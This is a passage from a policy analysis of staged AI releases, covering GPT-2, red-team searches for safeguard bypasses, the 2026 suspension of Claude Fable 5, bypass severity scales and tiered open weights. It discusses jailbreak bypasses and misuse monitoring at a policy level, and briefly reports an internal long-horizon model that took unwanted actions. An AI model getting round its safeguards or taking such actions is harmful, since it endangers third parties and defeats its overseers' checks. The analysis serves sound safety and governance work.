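Later events suggest that the quiet stages of GPT-2's release were a fair guide to that model but a poor one to its successors. Jack Clark, who had worked on the release as OpenAI's policy director, wrote five years later in the newsletter issue *Import AI 375* that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. They spread once products such as ChatGPT had made the technology easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had warned that a simple interface could let unskilled people misuse such models,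 though they could not predict when.

### Criticism of the GPT-2 release

Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists try the full model while denying it to academics, and had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, because no company could issue a patch for convincing fake news.

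People working on AI policy were more positive, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Oren Etzioni, whose institute also staged the release of a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual process but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted.

Clark later accepted part of the criticism. He thought OpenAI had done too few experiments to support its warnings, though he considered the comparison of real and synthetic news articles a useful exception. He also suspected that the slow release had encouraged others to build similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. If so, the staged release shortened the delay it was meant to create. This is hard to check, since researchers had good scientific reasons to reproduce GPT-2 anyway. At least one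 person, the independent researcher Connor Leahy, openly defied OpenAI by announcing that he would publish his own copy of the model, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

The argument resumed in 2025, when OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presented GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which it linked to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, disagreed. He said that nobody had based the staging on that belief and that OpenAI had shared lessons at each step, according to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He worried that the new account would make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before slowing a release.

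Brundage has the better argument about the decision. Nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 would cause so little harm, and a good outcome doesn't show that the precaution was unreasonable. But EFF was right that OpenAI should have published a proper risk assessment with its warning.

### Reading a test result too widely

Before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private companies attacked the model's safeguards. In its June 2026 statement on the model's suspension, Anthropic said the testers had spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal bypass.

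The rule of three turns this result into a rough upper bound on how often the testers would find a universal bypass. If they worked for 3,000 hours with the same chance of success in every hour, the bound is 3/3,000, or one universal bypass per 1,000 hours. Twenty-five similar testers could put in 1,000 hours in one 40-hour week.

Even this bound applies only to more work of the same kind. Testers' chance of success varies from hour to hour, because they try the obvious methods first and may make progress that leads to success later. Someone with a new technique or better automated tools might succeed much faster. The result also becomes less informative over time, because misusers keep learning after testing stops.

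The result does not rule out narrow bypasses, and Anthropic said in the same statement that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to them. A reader who remembers only that thousands of hours of testing found no universal bypass might conclude that nobody can misuse the model, which Anthropic did not claim. Still, the safeguards withstood a serious attempt to defeat them, which is a good reason to expect them to stop most casual misusers.

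### When others relax

A safeguard can also make people less careful. Suppose criminals would use a model to attack a group of hospitals 100 times, and the hospitals' own defences would stop 90% of the attacks, so ten would succeed. If a safeguard prevents 80 of the attempts, the hospitals stop 18 of the remaining 20 and two succeed. But if the hospitals hear about the safeguard and postpone their security work until they stop only half of attacks, ten of the 20 succeed, as many as without the safeguard.

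Economists call it *risk compensation* when people take more risks because they feel safer. In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that the safety devices US law required in new cars had not reduced road deaths. His data over time suggested that the devices saved some people inside cars, but that pedestrian deaths and non-fatal accidents rose, as one would expect if drivers took more risks.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects or none. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat-belt laws and found that wearing seat belts reduced deaths overall. They found no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. In 2019, Mahsa Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of bicycle helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea that cyclists with helmets take more risks, and only two clearly supported it.

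Partial compensation usually leaves some benefit. In the hospital example, if the share of attacks stopped fell only from 90% to 80%, four attacks would succeed, which is still far fewer than ten. The evidence from roads is a reason to watch for risk compensation, but not to assume that it cancels a safeguard's effect.

It doesn't show how large the effect is for AI. A driver chooses how fast to drive and bears much of the risk, while a hospital manager choosing between security work and new beds may have only a company's announcement to judge the risk by. The published tests of Anthropic's classifiers examined the safeguards, not the organisations that might rely on them, so they did not measure this effect. A direct study could compare how quickly hospitals install security updates before and after a developer announces new protections. The effect also matters during a defender-first window,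 because defenders who relax will waste the extra time it gives them.

Developers can reduce the risk of false assurance by describing what a safeguard does not stop as prominently as what it does. A hospital has less reason to postpone its software updates if it reads "We block most requests to write exploits, but attackers can use other models" than if it reads "our model is protected against cyber misuse".

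### What withholding leaves unknown

The strongest reply to all this is that a developer who releases nothing learns even less about real use and gets almost no evidence about misuse, while a small stage gives at least weak evidence.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, supports this reply. OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and began with a private trial in 2020, so it could see how people used the model. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company stopped hundreds of people or groups who tried to misuse the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people acting out racist fantasies.

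OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier propaganda campaigns had involved people writing long texts. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content might be the bigger problem. This would have been hard to discover without real users.

These findings come from OpenAI, which profits from releasing models. The hundreds it stopped don't show how common misuse was, because nobody knows how many it missed. OpenAI itself asked what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

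Developers can learn some things from internal use, without any public release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on tasks for long periods, which the company first gave to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, began monitoring whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Internal use is suited to finding this kind of problem because a model can take an unwanted action whoever is using it. It reveals much less about misuse, which depends on who the users are.

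Lessons from one model also may not fully apply to the next. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that learning from successive releases works best when they are frequent and each changes little, and that OpenAI's newer systems might differ too much from earlier ones. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful capabilities before the developer had fully dealt with them.

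Whether the lesson is worth that exposure depends on the harm. A developer can reasonably allow some medical spam in order to learn about it, since the damage is limited and the developer can block the senders. It should not find out how well a biology safeguard works by waiting for someone to make a pathogen, so for dangers like that it has to rely on testers and on withholding the capability, even though it will learn less about real use.

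### Making a stage informative

A stage is most informative when its users resemble those of the next one. A developer planning to open a model to everyone on a waiting list could first admit a random sample of the list instead of the most reputable customers on it. The sample would still miss anyone who avoids signing up while the company is watching closely. If the potential harm is too serious to risk with random users, the developer can start with vetted users, but should then treat the first stage open to unvetted users as a new experiment.

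The developer also needs to know what share of misuse it would notice. It can estimate this by planting testers among the users without telling the staff who monitor accounts. If the monitors catch 20 of 50 testers, s is roughly 40%. Real misusers may be better at hiding, so the developer should probably assume a lower figure.

Finally, the developer should decide before the stage begins what results would stop it from widening access. Suppose it will accept at most 100 cases of a certain harm in the next month. With 5,000 quiet users and an s of 40%, the upper bound on the rate is 3/(5,000 × 0.4), or 0.15%, so the next stage should have at most about 67,000 users. To admit a million, the developer would first need 75,000 quiet users. It could also commit to stopping if the monitors catch fewer than 20 of the planted testers, or if anyone finds a universal bypass. It should write these limits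 down in advance because, by the end of a stage, it may have customers waiting and a launch date to meet, and it will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

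## Tightening, widening and withdrawing access

Limits written down before a stage begins are useful only if the developer can act on them when the stage goes badly. It can with a hosted model but not with open weights, so it needs much stronger evidence before publishing weights.

### What the power to withdraw is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a release has a 70% chance of doing good, with a net gain of 5 units a month, and a 30% chance of doing harm, with a net loss of 20 units a month. It expects a comparable model to be freely available in two years whatever it decides, so it counts only the next 24 months. The numbers are invented. The last column gives the highest chance of harm at which each option is at least as good as waiting.

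| Option | Total if the release does good | Total if it does harm | Expected total | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hosted release, withdrawn after 2 months if harmful | 120 | −40 | 72 | 75% |
| Hosted release, withdrawn after 12 months if harmful | 120 | −240 | 12 | 33% |
| Open weights | 120 | −480 | −60 | 20% |

The developer is equally unsure about the model in every row. A hosted release is better than waiting, and waiting is better than publishing the weights, only because the developer can end a hosted release. If the developer takes more than 14 months to notice the harm and act, waiting would have been better. Open weights may bring benefits that hosted access doesn't, but even if those benefits doubled the monthly gain, the expected total for open weights would be 24, well below 72.

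Withdrawing access is much less useful against harm that happens all at once. If a system could cause an irreversible disaster in the first month, ending access in the second would be too late to prevent it.

### When a stage ends by accident

The hosted stage of Stable Diffusion lasted 12 days before the weights leaked. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, and sometimes months or years. The leak therefore ended the stage before anyone could have learned much from it. Stability AI also lost the ability to withdraw the model, though it had never decided that the evidence justified giving up that ability.

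In the example above, a leak at the start would turn the hosted release into an open one, with an expected total of −60 instead of 72. A 10% chance of such a leak lowers the hosted release's expected total to about 59. Part of this risk exists even without a release, because a thief can also steal withheld weights. A developer that would consider open weights a disaster should secure them before the first stage and be careful about giving partners copies.

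### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary scheme in which the US government would examine certain models before any other outsider, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British security think tank RUSI. The threshold for including a model in the scheme is classified.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, who could use it for defensive security work.

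On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

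Mythos 5 returned first. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, presumably because it knew who they were. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 19 days offline.

Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to give the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release.

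### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", according to RUSI. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the bypass to the company only verbally.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller explanation two days later. He claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix a bypass and that the controls were meant to make it do so, the news agency ANI reports in *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026). He urged the company to cooperate so that the government could lift the controls quickly. Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, also supported the order.

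CNAS similarly says that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the bypass and disable the model. Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company that considers a bypass trivial may see no reason to take a model offline for it.

Some officials instead complained to Axios that Anthropic had released Fable 5 without waiting for the government to set up the clearinghouse planned under the executive order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. One also accused the company of knowing that a bypass was possible. That accusation is weak, because Anthropic had said so publicly at launch and a bypass is possible with every other frontier model too.

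The government had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic had sued. RUSI sees the order partly as a demonstration of what Washington can do to an AI company. It is hard to tell from outside how much the bypass and the dispute each contributed to the order.

### Whether one narrow bypass justifies a recall

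Anthropic's main objection, made on 12 June, was that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so a rule of recalling any model with one would halt new releases by all the leading companies. It also said that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, and its later tests found that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same tasks.

Outside evidence partly supports this. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she seemed to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon researchers' paper. She said the flaws it described were either already public or planted by the researchers, and concluded that the findings should never have led to an export control. She isn't neutral, since she signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But her description agrees with Anthropic's, and the government has not published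 evidence against it.

The best argument for the order is that officials could not be sure of this on 12 June. A source they considered highly credible had given them a report about a model with the same abilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The company vouching for the safeguards was also selling the product. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, harshly criticized the order but accepted that the White House needs the power to take a model offline and deserves some deference when it claims an emergency.

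Uncertainty can justify a pause even when the model is probably safe. The release in the earlier example gains 5 units a month if it does good and loses 20 if it does harm. Pausing it for a one-month investigation prevents a loss of 20 if it is harmful and gives up a gain of 5 if it isn't, so the pause is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 20%. If an unnecessary pause also disrupts users and loses another 10 units, the threshold rises to about 43%.

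A partial restriction may need less evidence than a full shutdown. Suppose the developer can halve the harm by blocking one kind of task, but loses 1 unit if the release is harmless. With a 30% chance of harm, this restriction gains 2.3 units on average, while a full shutdown loses 4.5. Anthropic could perhaps have switched off coding help in Fable 5 during the investigation and left the rest of the model running, much as it had launched the model with nearly all biology blocked. The order did not allow this because it restricted people by nationality rather than by what they were doing.

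Based on what is now public, the order was probably a mistake, though a short pause to examine the report would have been easier to defend. Anthropic does not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants them to do so under a statute, through a transparent process based on technical facts. RUSI cites the EU's AI Act as an example of a published legal basis, since it sets out when the EU's AI Office can demand information about a model and evaluate it.

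### What the suspension cost

Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost it without notice. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for indirect uses too, such as a sales platform that sends requests to the model automatically or a coding tool that foreign employees can reach. Switching to another model could mean repeating tests and checking promises made to customers. This disruption grows as more people depend on a model, so withdrawing it at an early stage is less disruptive than withdrawing it after a year of general use.

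Defenders lost access as well. More than 100 security experts and executives warned in the open letter that the controls took away defenders' best tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. But they also argued that other models could find flaws just as Anthropic's could. If so, a security team that lost Fable 5 could have switched to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 without losing much.

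The argument about defenders is much stronger for Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic, no public equivalent. Its users were the selected partners that early access was meant to help, and nobody had accused them of misuse. Partners outside the United States lost the most. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the wider group of domestic and international partners.

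A recall can also affect which models people choose later. RUSI argues that the suspension showed allied countries they could lose a US model overnight, which may encourage them to build their own or rely on open-weight models. If many users moved to open weights for that reason, developers and governments would be less able to restrict access in a later emergency.

The order may have led OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* links the episode to that decision, though the timing alone does not establish the cause.

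Removing one model also protects third parties only if misusers cannot easily switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the restored Fable 5's safeguards were much harder to bypass than those of two rival models. Recalling any model with a publicised bypass could therefore remove a well-protected model and leave less protected ones on sale.

### Rating the severity of a bypass

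Anthropic published its draft severity scale in July 2026 and was developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a bypass on four axes and add up the scores to get its level, from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The last column of this table shows how the axes apply to the bypass Amazon reported, based on public accounts.

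| Axis | What it measures | The bypass Amazon reported |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools | None in Anthropic's tests, because weaker models did the same tasks |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | Probably above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | How little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Probably low, because Moussouris described several manual steps |
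| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | High, once the press had described it |

The Amazon bypass would get level 0 if it provided no capability gain, even though anyone could read about it. If the government had evidence that the bypass gave attackers something other models could not, the other three axes would count and the level could be higher. The dispute over the recall depends mostly on the measurement of capability gain, which Anthropic made itself. Anthropic also drafted the scale after the suspension, so a score of zero is consistent with its position but is not new evidence for it.

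Anthropic explains the moving baseline using the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Measuring a bypass against existing tools makes sense when deciding whether a recall would prevent any harm. But the draft counts other AI models among those tools, so one company's weak safeguards can lower the scores given to bypasses of other companies' models. As with marginal risk, each assessment can look reasonable while the total danger rises.

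Adding the scores can also give bypasses of very different severity the same total. A bypass with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same sum as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first might help an expert find a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, while the second might be a minor nuisance. Anthropic therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which assessors can raise if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough on its own.

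In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar framework. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores each axis from 0 to 3 and gives capability gain the most weight. A 3 for capability gain means the bypassed model is about as useful for cyberattacks as one without safeguards. The forum stressed that a developer should still address a bypass that scores zero, but that its ordinary security procedures are enough.

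### No agreed rule for cutting access

By December 2026, developers and governments had not agreed on when a bypass must lead to a suspension. The forum was taking comments on its framework until 21 December and advised against relying on it before then. A rating also doesn't determine the response, and Anthropic's draft doesn't commit the company to shutting down a model at any level.

CNAS comes closer to a rule by proposing that the government match its response to the risk. The responses range from fixing the bypass, through broader safeguard changes and user identity checks, to cutting off public access. CNAS's four axes include *depth*, which Anthropic's scale lacks as a separate axis. Depth measures whether a bypass works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone. This matters for withdrawal because a bypass that survives a long task could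 let someone automate much of an attack before the developer notices.

CNAS does not specify which score should trigger which response. A usable rule would need those thresholds, a deadline for checking the report, and someone other than the developer to check it. It would also need a test for restoring access. Without one, a temporary suspension could last as long as the negotiations do.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal from November, argues that AI has no equivalent of the hazard categories used for nuclear facilities. It proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI, and the safeguards each level requires, within six months. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance. With such a system, a regulator could ask whether a bypass had left a model below the standard for its level, which is clearer than asking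 whether the bypass sounds alarming.

### Widening access again

Anthropic tightened Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June and later loosened others. Its August update to the biology classifier widened access to one part of a subject and kept the most dangerous part closed.

The developer later loosened the cybersecurity safeguards as well. Fable 5.1 let ordinary users look for software flaws, so they could do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do in June. This does not prove that the June restriction was wrong, because a developer can reasonably block a use at first and allow it after examining it.

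Anthropic had explained in July how it would decide such cases. It wanted to let Fable 5 find flaws that other widely available models could find, since defenders would benefit and attackers would gain little. It would keep blocking searches for flaws that only the best human experts could find. It would also keep blocking requests to write exploits or test networks by attacking them until it had better ways to restrict these uses to trustworthy users.

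Under this approach, Anthropic can widen access as its rivals improve, even if its own safeguards stay the same. That is sensible for a hosted model, because Anthropic can restrict access again if attackers benefit more than it expected. Developers should be more careful about using the same reasoning to publish weights, because they can't take the weights back if their comparison with rivals was wrong.

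### Open weights in tiers

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers for open-weight models too, with openness depending on tested safety. AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons to test what models can do in specific threat scenarios, and would set thresholds based on the results. Most models could remain fully open. If a model crossed a threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only vetted researchers download it, as UK Biobank does with health data. Other people could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers.

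The proposal responds to an inconsistency. In 2025, Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous. Running the same risk tests on both models would show whether they were.

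Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the plan. Researchers may share the files, as Solaiman warned, and ending a researcher's permission does not delete their copy. Licences also offer limited protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A sandbox lets the developer withdraw access, so it is the better choice when the developer is still unsure about the model.

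The tests for an open tier must also be stricter than those for a hosted release. In the first table, the developer could accept a 75% chance of harm with a hosted model that it would withdraw within two months, but only 20% with open weights. A successful hosted stage is not enough evidence for an open release, because classifiers and account monitoring may have prevented much of the misuse, and neither comes with the downloaded weights. Testers should therefore try to remove the model's built-in safeguards, as misusers would, and then examine it.

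Researchers are working on models that resist such tampering, and on ways to erase dangerous knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. If these methods worked reliably, more models could pass the tests for open release. Özcan and colleagues consider them promising but at an early stage. Until they improve, developers have to settle any doubts about an open-weight model before publishing it, as OpenAI tried to do in 2025 when it delayed its open-weight model over safety concerns.
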